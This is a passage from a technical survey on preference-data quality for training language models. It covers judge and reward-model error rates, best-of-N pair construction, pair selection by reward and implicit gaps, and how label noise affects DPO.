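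Turning off randomness makes a judge look more reliable than it is. When Feng and colleagues did this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but disagreement due to the wording of the instructions rose from about 1 percentage point to 5. A judge that picks one answer slightly more often under a given wording now picks it almost every time. Repeating identical calls therefore adds almost no information, and extra calls are more useful if they swap the order of the answers or change the wording.

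### A judge's own outputs

When a pair contains one response from the judge and one from another model, the judge may prefer its own. One can test for this by comparing, on pairs with gold labels, how often the judge picks its own response with how often that response is better. Using a judge from a different model family reduces the risk.

Yao and colleagues found a related problem in pairs where the same model wrote both responses. GPT-4o was worse at ordering its own wrong answers than those of other models. On three of the four tasks, counting only the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps, it ordered an average of 67% of pairs correctly when other models had written the answers and 56% when it had written them itself. These averages leave out the fourth task because its figures for GPT-4o's answers look unreliable. Three judges scored exactly 80%, 20% and 40% on them, which suggests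 that there were very few pairs.

A plausible explanation is that a model that has learned something false makes the same mistake when answering and when judging. Favouritism can't be the cause, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair. Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, which were weaker judges overall, reached 60% and 59% on GPT-4o's answers. The comparison is loose, though, because each judge's widest gaps were on different pairs.

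The same could happen with LLM-jp-4. All the responses in its pairs come from the model being trained, but gpt-oss-120b, which judged them, also wrote most of that model's fine-tuning data. If the model learned a mistake from that data, the judge probably won't penalize it.

A second judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that score answers against written criteria. On health questions, three language models repeated another judge's wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In one set of tests across several datasets, the combined verdict of the three never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. Picking the best judge on the same data somewhat overstates its accuracy, but combining the judges should have helped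 if their errors had been independent.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A reward model is most reliable on material like its training pairs. Malik and colleagues showed this by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on two collections and testing it on choices among four responses, where random choice would score 25%. Trained on the GPT-4o-ordered pairs, it picked the factually accurate response 74.3% of the time and the one that stayed on topic 71.3% of the time. Trained on the Skywork collection, 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets, it scored 62.9% on accuracy and 93.7% on staying on topic. Training on both collections gave 73.3% and 88.9%, close to the better figure in each case.

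Reward models can also rank answers that are equally good. Malik and colleagues tested this with questions that have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good labeller should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. If a reward model scores "red" well above "green" and all the sampled answers are right, pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest will train the language model to avoid a right answer.

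### Published error rates

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates from work published up to early 2024. Crowd workers disagreed with the reference labels on 19% to 37% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Model judges disagreed on 15% to about 41% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and reward models on 21% to 37%. Some of this disagreement comes from errors in the reference labels. Gao and colleagues summarise the noise as 20% to 40%, a range that is still useful for older datasets but was not measured on newer labellers.

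RewardBench 2 gives more recent figures for reward models and judges. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. In five of its six domains, the labeller must give the one good response a higher score than three bad ones, or pick it out of the four. The source of the gold label differs between domains:

| Domain | Source of the gold label | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
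|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Two language models agree | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | A program checks the response | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | The bad responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4% | 80.5% |

The figures for factual accuracy are the hardest to interpret because they partly measure agreement with other models. Both labellers are weakest on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A few lines of code can check whether a response follows such an instruction, so a developer with many of these prompts should use a program to label the pairs.

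Each prompt involves three comparisons, so these figures are not ordering accuracies. A reward model fails on a prompt when at least one of the three bad responses outscores the good one. If it fails on a share $f$ of prompts, its noise rate on single pairs is between $f/3$ and $f$. The Skywork model fails on 22.4% of the mathematics prompts, so it puts between 7.5% and 22.4% of the pairs in the wrong order. For precise instructions, the range is 11% to 34%. *RM-OPD* (2026) scores RewardBench 2 as three separate pairs per prompt, so its figures are higher for the same labeller and can't be compared with those in the table.

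Smaller judges can be tested on several benchmarks at once. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained Qwen3 judges with a reward based partly on the judge's own repeated verdicts, without any human labels. Their results for the 8-billion-parameter judge, before and after training, were:

| Benchmark | Source of the gold label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | The preferred response in existing datasets | 81.6% | 85.6% |
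| PPE Preference | Users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 63.8% | 67.7% |
| RM-Bench | The response without the inserted error | 75.8% | 78.3% |
| RMB | GPT-4 ratings that people verified | 78.8% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 54.3% | 56.9% |

The untrained judge's apparent error rate ranges from 18% to 46%. It is highest on JudgeBench partly because Liang and colleagues counted a pair as right only if the judge chose correctly in both orders. A judge that always preferred the first response would score 0% under this rule and 50% under ordinary scoring. The judge's accuracy would be higher than 54.3% on pairs where its two verdicts matched. Accuracy is low on Chatbot Arena because the voters themselves often disagree.

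Scores on the original RewardBench, from 2024, probably overstate how accurately many labellers order pairs. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, although part of that drop comes from comparing four responses instead of two. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older test.

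In Landesberg's direct comparisons, even GPT-5 disagreed with the reference on about 19% of the pairs it ordered, though the strongest judges of late 2026 may do better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found in one experiment that the most accurate labeller was not the best one to train with.

When judges are asked whether a single response is correct, they tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges checked another model's answers in 20 combinations of models and formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Like the errors of language models that check answers against a key, these mostly produce pairs of two wrong answers rather than reversed pairs.

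### Voting against a reward model

Prasad and colleagues compared their voting method with ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model with 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM scored the sampled solutions to each problem, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring solutions formed the pair. The researchers then checked how both methods ordered their pairs against the correct answers.

ArmoRM put more pairs in the wrong order than voting did on GSM8K, MATH and the ZebraLogic puzzles. On ZebraLogic, voting also ordered 12.3% more pairs correctly. Voting left more ties, but ScPO gives tied pairs a weight of zero, so they don't affect training.

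Fewer wrong orders don't by themselves mean that voting is more accurate, because a labeller that ties on hard pairs avoids mistakes by skipping them. For example, a reward model that orders 100 decisive pairs with 20 mistakes has an accuracy of 80%. A vote that ties on 30 of those pairs and makes 15 mistakes on the other 70 has fewer wrong orders but an accuracy of only 79%. The ZebraLogic result is stronger because voting had both more correct orders and fewer wrong ones, so its accuracy over the pairs it ordered must have been higher.

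ArmoRM had an advantage on the two mathematics sets because its developers trained it on the training problems of both. For MATH, that data included human judgements of individual solution steps. ArmoRM still ordered more pairs wrongly there than voting did. The logic puzzles were unlike anything in its training data, which probably explains why it did so poorly on them.

ArmoRM and voting supplied training pairs for very different numbers of problems. In the first round on ZebraLogic, ArmoRM supplied a pair for all 1,000 puzzles, and voting for only about 400. The difference was even larger on the original MATH problems. Voting used a threshold to discard doubtful pairs, which may explain part of its advantage in the later training results. A reward model could use a threshold too, so a fairer test would have kept only the ArmoRM pairs with the widest reward gaps, as many as there were voted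 pairs.

Reward models have also improved since then. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on the mathematics prompts in RewardBench 2 from 62.8% in its first version to 77.6% in its second. The comparison with ArmoRM is good evidence that voting can beat an unsuitable reward model on an unfamiliar task, but much weaker evidence about how voting would compare with a current reward model.

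### Choosing between two wrong answers

Two wrong answers tie when graded against an answer key, but one may be closer to the truth. If the shortest route between two points in a network has length 10, 12 is a better wrong answer than 20. On hard problems all of a model's samples may be wrong, so a labeller that could order them would provide pairs for prompts that otherwise yield none.

Yao and colleagues tested this on four tasks. They sampled ten answers per question from each of three models, removed the correct ones, and had models judge which of two remaining answers was less wrong. The gold label came from a measure of closeness for each task:

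- For knowledge puzzles with three blanks, it was the share of blanks filled correctly.
- For shortest routes, it was how close the route came to the shortest possible length.
- For short biographies, it was the share of statements that Wikipedia passages supported.
- For common-sense questions, it was another model's estimate of how plausible the answer was.

The first two are exact calculations, while the last is itself a model's opinion.

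The judges either compared two answers or rated each one from 0 to 5. For ratings, Yao and colleagues kept only the pairs with the widest score gaps, either the top half or the top tenth. Accuracy over all four tasks was as follows:

| Judge | Comparison, one order | Comparison, both orders agree | Ratings, widest half of gaps | Ratings, widest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
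| GPT-3.5 | 49.4% | 53.6% | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 62.4% | 64.1% | 70.9% |

Averaged over the three judges, ratings were right for 58% of pairs in the top half and 62% in the top tenth. The paper's figures imply about 37% when no pairs were removed. Most of that difference comes from ties, which counted as failures, because the judges often gave the same score to answers that were wrong to different degrees. The rise from the top half to the top tenth better shows how much a wide gap helps. For GPT-4o, keeping only the top tenth instead of the top half cut the noise rate from 36% to 29% but discarded four fifths of the pairs in the top half.

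Simpler signals did little better than chance. Preferring the more common of two wrong answers was right about 56% of the time. Preferring the longer answer was right 49% of the time, or 47% among the pairs with the largest differences in length.

Even these noisy pairs were useful for training. Yao and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on sets of 4,000 pairs in which both answers were wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the tasks and ways of ordering the pairs. The largest gains were on finding shortest routes, where training on the tenth of the model's own answer pairs with the widest gaps between GPT-4o's scores raised accuracy from 14.2% to 29.2%.

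Pairs ordered by the closeness measure itself, which have no errors by that standard, raised it to only 18.2%. Many of those pairs had only a small gap between the two answers, so the wide gaps in GPT-4o's pairs may have mattered more than its mistakes. When correct answers were available, pairing a right answer with a wrong one worked even better. The best version raised accuracy by an average of 13.4 points on the three tasks where Yao and colleagues tried it.

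## Choosing which responses to pair and which pairs to keep

A developer who has scored several responses to a prompt still has to pick two to pair. Five responses can form 10 pairs, and 200 can form 19,900. The usual rule, which LLM-jp-4 follows, marks the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. This gives the widest reward gap, which makes the order more likely to be correct. Another common rule pairs the highest-scoring response with a random other response, so the labeller only has to find the best one.

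If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the average reward gap under each rule, in standard deviations of those scores, is:

| Samples | Highest against lowest | Highest against random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Drawing more samples should therefore give better chosen responses and more reliable orders. In practice, the trained model doesn't always benefit.

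### Highest against lowest as samples increase

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the usual rule with DPO on four models: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and two base models they had fine-tuned themselves. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 varied instructions. Each model generated between 5 and 200 responses per prompt, and ArmoRM scored them. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with a reference model's answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

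Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 23.8%. Training on highest-lowest pairs raised it to 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt and 46.9% with 20, but to only 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. As the number of samples grew, the Mistral instruction model also improved slightly and then declined, and neither base model improved consistently.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for better pairs. They drew 200 samples per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They took seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 kinds of pair. They trained each of the four models on each kind, producing 84 trained models.

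The best pairs usually combined a response two standard deviations above the mean with a response two standard deviations below it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.2% with these pairs, about 3 points more than with the highest and lowest of 5 samples, and 5 points more than with the highest and lowest of the same 200 samples. Pairs of nearly equal responses worked poorly. Combining a response two standard deviations above the mean with a response one standard deviation above it gave 34.6%. Even so, none of the 84 models did worse than its starting point.

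A check with 400 samples per prompt, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct only, shows the pattern in more detail:

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4% | |

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the position two standard deviations below the mean. But with 805 questions, the standard error of an ordinary win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so the three middle rows of the first column are practically equal. The table gives much stronger evidence against using the lowest response, or one nearly as good as the chosen response, as the rejected response.

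They also tried rejecting responses three and four standard deviations below the mean, which worked about as badly as rejecting the lowest. This result adds little, because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is on average only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to either position would usually have been the lowest one.

### Lowest of five against highest of all

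The practical rule that Xiao and colleagues recommend is simple:

1. Sample many responses to each prompt and score them.
2. Take five of them at random, and use the lowest-scoring of the five as the rejected response.
3. Use the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen response.

The lowest-scoring of five responses is meant to approximate the position two standard deviations below the mean. If scores were normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table suggests this gap hardly matters. As the number of samples grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected one stays ordinary.

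All four models improved as the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct slipped slightly between 100 and 200. With a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, the gains levelled off but did not reverse. Sampling at this scale takes considerable compute, since 200 samples for each of 60,000 prompts means generating and scoring 12 million responses.

### Whether overfitting explains the decline

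Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They showed that training loss was lowest on highest-lowest pairs and fell further with more samples, but the win rate did not rise. This is consistent with overfitting, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the pairs become too easy. If the lowest-scoring of 400 responses is garbled or off topic, a model can learn to tell it from the best one without learning much about good answers. Measuring loss on held-out pairs would help separate the two explanations, because it should rise if the model is overfitting and stay low if the pairs are too easy.

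Their theoretical argument is weaker. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ normal scores grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ here is the standard deviation of the scores. They insert this gap into the logistic loss, which flattens out for wide gaps, and conclude that the learning signal fades. But the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, which only determine which responses form the pair and in which order. At the start of DPO, every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, however wide its reward gap.

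### What a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse the related problem of fitting a reward model to pairs whose chosen response is the best of $N$ samples. They assume that the labeller always finds the best one. In the simplest version of the problem, the rejected response is a fresh random sample instead of one of the $N$. The Bradley-Terry loss then has an exact solution:

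$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

$P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the sampling model generates $y$, $P_{\text{best}}$ is the probability that $y$ is the best of $N$ samples, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A response gets a high reward if picking the best of $N$ makes it much more likely.

When every single response is rare, this becomes

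$$r(x,y) \approx (N-1)\log F(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

where $F(x,y)$ is the share of the sampling model's responses that are no better than $y$. The reward model therefore learns how a response ranks among the model's other responses, and it orders every pair correctly. It does not learn how large the differences in quality are.

With $N = 2$, the learned reward gap between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles is $\log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, which corresponds to a 64% chance of preferring the better one. With $N = 16$, the gap is 15 times as wide, or 8.8, and the better one is almost certain to be preferred. Responses at the 99th and 90th percentiles are only 0.10 apart when $N = 2$, because few responses rank between them. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of $N$ samples, the learned reward is approximately $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, and the gap between the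 99th and 90th percentiles at $N = 2$ widens to 2.4. Highest-lowest pairs should therefore help more in separating good responses from excellent ones.

In real datasets both responses come from the same $N$ samples, so the chosen response is always the better one. Widening the gaps between the reward model's scores can then always lower the loss further, so there is no finite solution. For reward models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the simplified one as $N$ grows. The difference shrinks at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ when the rejected response is picked at random, and exponentially when it is the lowest-scoring one.

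Wider learned gaps help because small estimation errors are less likely to reverse an order. But a larger $N$ also concentrates the comparisons on fewer responses. With random rejected responses, nearly every comparison eventually involves the top response. With highest-lowest pairs, the dataset approaches a single comparison between the best response and the worst, and responses of middling quality are almost never compared. Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss of connectedness with

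$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{E_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are any two candidate reward models, $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ are their reward gaps on a pair, and $E$ is the average over training or test pairs. A small $\lambda$ means that two reward models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs. The learned gaps grow in proportion to $N$, while the bounds on $\lambda$ shrink exponentially. In the paper's accuracy guarantee, the error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$, so raising $N$ helps at first and can later do harm.

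They recommend generating many responses per prompt (a large $N$) when labelled pairs are scarce, and using a small $N$ with more prompts when pairs are plentiful. On synthetic data, $N = 2$ matched or beat larger values from 8,192 pairs onward, and it led $N = 8$ by up to 10 points at 131,072 pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, a small $N$ never overtook a large one. There, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$, although the smaller dataset required twice as many generated responses. Highest-lowest pairs beat highest-random pairs when there were few pairs, and the two rules performed alike when there were many.

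The advice about scarce labels is based on counting each pair as one label, whatever $N$ is. A knockout tournament needs $N - 1$ comparisons to find the best of $N$ responses, or 15 for $N = 16$. The paper states that it needs about $\log_2 N$, which is the number of rounds. If annotators can compare only two responses at a time, a large $N$ therefore uses labels much less efficiently than the theory suggests.

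All these experiments stop at the reward model, so they can't show why DPO declined in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Lost connectedness may also explain the decline, because a model trained only on extreme responses gets little guidance about the ordinary ones it usually writes.

### Useful and incidental differences

A reward gap measures how much better the chosen response is, but the two responses also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, define a score that compares the two kinds of difference, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

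$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator grows with the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. In the denominator, $e$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The term $p$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses.

ArmoRM's reward gaps average only 0.01 to 0.04 in these datasets. Suppose one pair has a gap of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 49. Its DCRM is $0.01/450$, or 0.000022. A second pair with a gap of 0.03, an edit distance of 150 and a log-probability difference of 29 has a DCRM of $0.0075/180$, or 0.000042, so it ranks higher despite its smaller gap.

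Huang and Goyal trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on datasets with different average DCRM. A dataset's average DCRM correlated with the resulting gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the log-probability difference. Part of the correlation with DCRM may reflect where the responses came from, since pairs sampled from the model being trained had the highest DCRM.

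One comparison kept the responses fixed and varied how the preferred one was chosen. Each pair contained one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from the weaker Mistral 7B. When the reward model ArmoRM chose the preferred response, Llama 3.2 1B improved from 14.2% to 20.0%. When the Gemma response was always preferred, Llama fell to 10.3%. Gemma's responses had consistent stylistic quirks, such as more emojis, and the trained model learned them.

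To build pairs with a high DCRM, Huang and Goyal propose "best-of-$N^2$" pairing. Given $N$ responses, they calculate the score for every possible pair and keep the best one. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Source of responses | Llama 2 7B: usual pairs | Llama 2 7B: highest DCRM | Llama 3.2 1B: usual pairs | Llama 3.2 1B: highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% |
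| Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemma and Mistral | 14.1% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last row overstates the new rule's benefit because the usual pairs came from only one response per model, while the new rule could choose among several. Llama 2 gained nothing from its own responses, possibly because they already resembled each other.

The reward gap is the essential part of the formula. Without it, the rule picks the two most similar responses, and Llama 2's win rate with its own responses dropped to 14.8%. Leaving out edit distance raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the scores on two other tests.

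### Keeping pairs with large reward gaps

After pairing, a developer may decide to train on only some of the prompts. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, first trained a reward model on the human-labelled pairs of HH-RLHF and used it to measure each pair's reward gap. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps, and used those to train language models by reinforcement learning. They also tried the same kind of selection with DPO. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set:

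| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-gap subset | Share kept in wide-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The subset figures are the best of several sizes and so are somewhat too high, but this applies equally to the random subsets.

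Cleaner labels probably explain much of the gain. GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the human label on 83% of the pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, but on fewer than half in the fifth with the narrowest. When Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the narrowest gaps instead, the reward models ordered fewer than half the test pairs correctly. Reward models trained on the widest-gap pairs were no more accurate on test pairs than the one trained on all the pairs, but they predicted the preferred response with more confidence.

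Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, require a wide gap on two measures. One is the reward gap from an external reward model. The other is the implicit reward gap, which is the DPO margin without the factor $\beta$. They calculate it with a small model that they have trained on a random sample of the pairs. Each gap becomes a rough probability that the marked order is right, and the probabilities combine as

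$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Combining two values of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5, so a pair needs high values on both measures to rank near the top. Training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback pairs beat training on the full dataset by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

Deng and colleagues found that a pair's implicit gap and reward gap were only weakly correlated. Many pairs with a large implicit gap had a small or even strongly negative reward gap. Even pairs made from the responses that one strong reward model scored highest and lowest were often ambiguous under another reward model with a similar benchmark score.

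### Keeping pairs that a model finds hard

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gap. They reason that a model learns little from a pair it already orders correctly by a wide margin, because the DPO gradient for that pair is small. They measure the gap with a separate Llama 3 model that has already had preference training, rather than with the model being trained.

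They used the selected pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

The hardest pairs consistently beat random ones by 0.9 to 1.3 points. They were less successful for training reward models. The paper reports that they beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but its table of RewardBench results shows this in 11 of 20 cases (55%). On the reasoning questions, a reward model trained on the hardest Skywork pairs scored 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for one trained on a random subset and 83.5% for one trained on the full dataset.

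The selection probably includes many mislabelled pairs. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, which puts first the pairs that the measuring model orders opposite to their labels. If the model does this for more than a tenth of all pairs, every selected pair will be one of them. The model will be wrong about some of these pairs, and the labels will be wrong for others.

Their test of different selection sizes on SHP supports the same conclusion. A reward model trained on the hardest 5% of pairs scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10% and 71.1% for the hardest 15%. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the lower score, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and a model trained on 10% of UltraFeedback, only about 6,000 pairs, scored 73.3%.

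*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), by contrast, found that dropping the hardest pairs improved DPO on all four models and both datasets tested. It measured difficulty by validation loss, which is high when the implicit gap is small or negative. Presenting easy pairs before hard ones made little difference by comparison. Dropping hard pairs helped more on a version of UltraFeedback with known labelling errors than on a cleaner dataset.

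### How far the two approaches conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "gap" for two measures. The reward gap is wide when a reward model scores the two responses very differently, and the implicit gap is small when a language model hasn't learned that difference. A pair can have both properties, which makes it a natural candidate for training.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* turns this idea into a score, which it calls alignment potential:

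$$M_{AP} = |r_w - r_l| - |\hat r_w - \hat r_l|$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The absolute values protect against some labelling errors. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so this mislabelled pair would rank near the top. With absolute values it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. Training on the top 40% by this score gave better results than selecting by either gap alone, for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

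Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how closely the gradient of each of 5,000 pairs matched the average gradient on a validation set, and found that pairs at both extremes can be harmful. They continued DPO separately on the bottom, middle and top thirds. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. The bottom third made the model worse at ordering held-out pairs, and the top third lowered the held-out loss at first but then raised it, a sign of overfitting.

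Computing these gradients takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues approximate them with two measures that need less: the DPO margin under the current model, and how much a pair's loss falls after training on the validation set. They keep the pairs in the middle range of both, which is 52% to 64% of the data. With DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the pairs kept by this rule gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 87.1% over the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 78.4% for all pairs, 80.9% for alignment potential and 61.2% for the discarded pairs. On Qwen3 8B, the rule and alignment potential were nearly equal, at 71.5% and 71.1%.

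| Study | Measure | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Reward gap | Widest 40% to 60% |
| Deng and colleagues | Reward gap and implicit gap | Widest on both, 10% |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Validation loss | All but the hardest |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit gap | Smallest 10% |
| *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* | Reward gap minus implicit gap | Highest 40% |
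| Zhang and colleagues | DPO margin and fall in loss | Middle 52% to 64% |

Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest implicit gap, whereas Qi and colleagues keep those with the smallest, and this conflict is unresolved. Both tested keeping 10% of UltraFeedback. Keeping large gaps beat the full dataset by at least 3 points, while keeping small gaps only matched it. This is only moderate evidence for keeping large gaps, because the models and training settings differed and Deng and colleagues also used the reward gap.

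Qi and colleagues also ran the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* as a baseline. When used to select 10% of the data, it improved reward models slightly more than random selection on all four datasets, but models trained on its selections with DPO never had a higher length-controlled win rate than those trained on random selections. The DPO result doesn't contradict the original paper's result, because dropping the hardest pairs is very different from keeping only the easiest tenth, most of which a model may already order correctly.

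Label noise probably explains much of the remaining disagreement about hard pairs, since the share that are mislabelled varies by dataset. A developer has more reason to keep hard pairs when the labels are reliable, such as those from an answer key. If the labels are noisy, it is safer to drop the pairs that a trained model most strongly orders opposite to their labels, or to check those pairs against gold labels.

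## How ordering accuracy affects the trained model

Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that labellers prefer A in 90% of comparisons. The reference model writes each response half the time. Over many comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for A equals the share of labels that favour A:

$$\sigma\big(\beta(d_A - d_B)\big) = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

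$d_A$ and $d_B$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of A and B since training began. When $\beta = 1$, the odds are 9 to 1, so the trained model writes A 90% of the time.

Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowers the share that favours A to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$, and the trained model then writes A 74% of the time. If a random half of the labels are reversed, the model writes A and B equally often.

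Developers often use a smaller $\beta$, which makes the ideal result much less sensitive to flips. At 0.1, the exponent $1/\beta$ is 10:

| Labels reversed | Labels that favour A | Odds of A, $\beta = 1$ | Odds of A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 20% | 74% | 2.8 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |
| 40% | 58% | 1.4 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 45% | 54% | 1.2 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
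| 50% | 50% | Even | Even |
| 60% | 42% | 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 25 |

With 20% of labels reversed and $\beta$ at 0.1, the model would still almost never write B. Random flips weaken the preference for A, but they reverse it only if they affect more than half the labels.

These odds assume unlimited data and perfect training. With few labels, flips also make it harder to tell which response is better. If A and B had only three labels, the majority would favour B 3% of the time without flips and 17% of the time with 20% flips. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so the model has to learn from many similar pairs, and it needs more of them when the labels are noisy.

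### How much a noisy pair is worth

Let $\varepsilon$ be the noise rate and $p$ the share of correct labels that favour A. After random flips, the share becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so the signal, meaning the distance from an even split, shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The random error in an average of $n$ labels shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. To restore the original ratio of signal to error, one therefore needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. Put the other way, a noisy pair is worth about $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean one:

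| Noise rate | Worth of one pair | Pairs needed to replace 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2,800 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6,300 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25,000 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100,000 |

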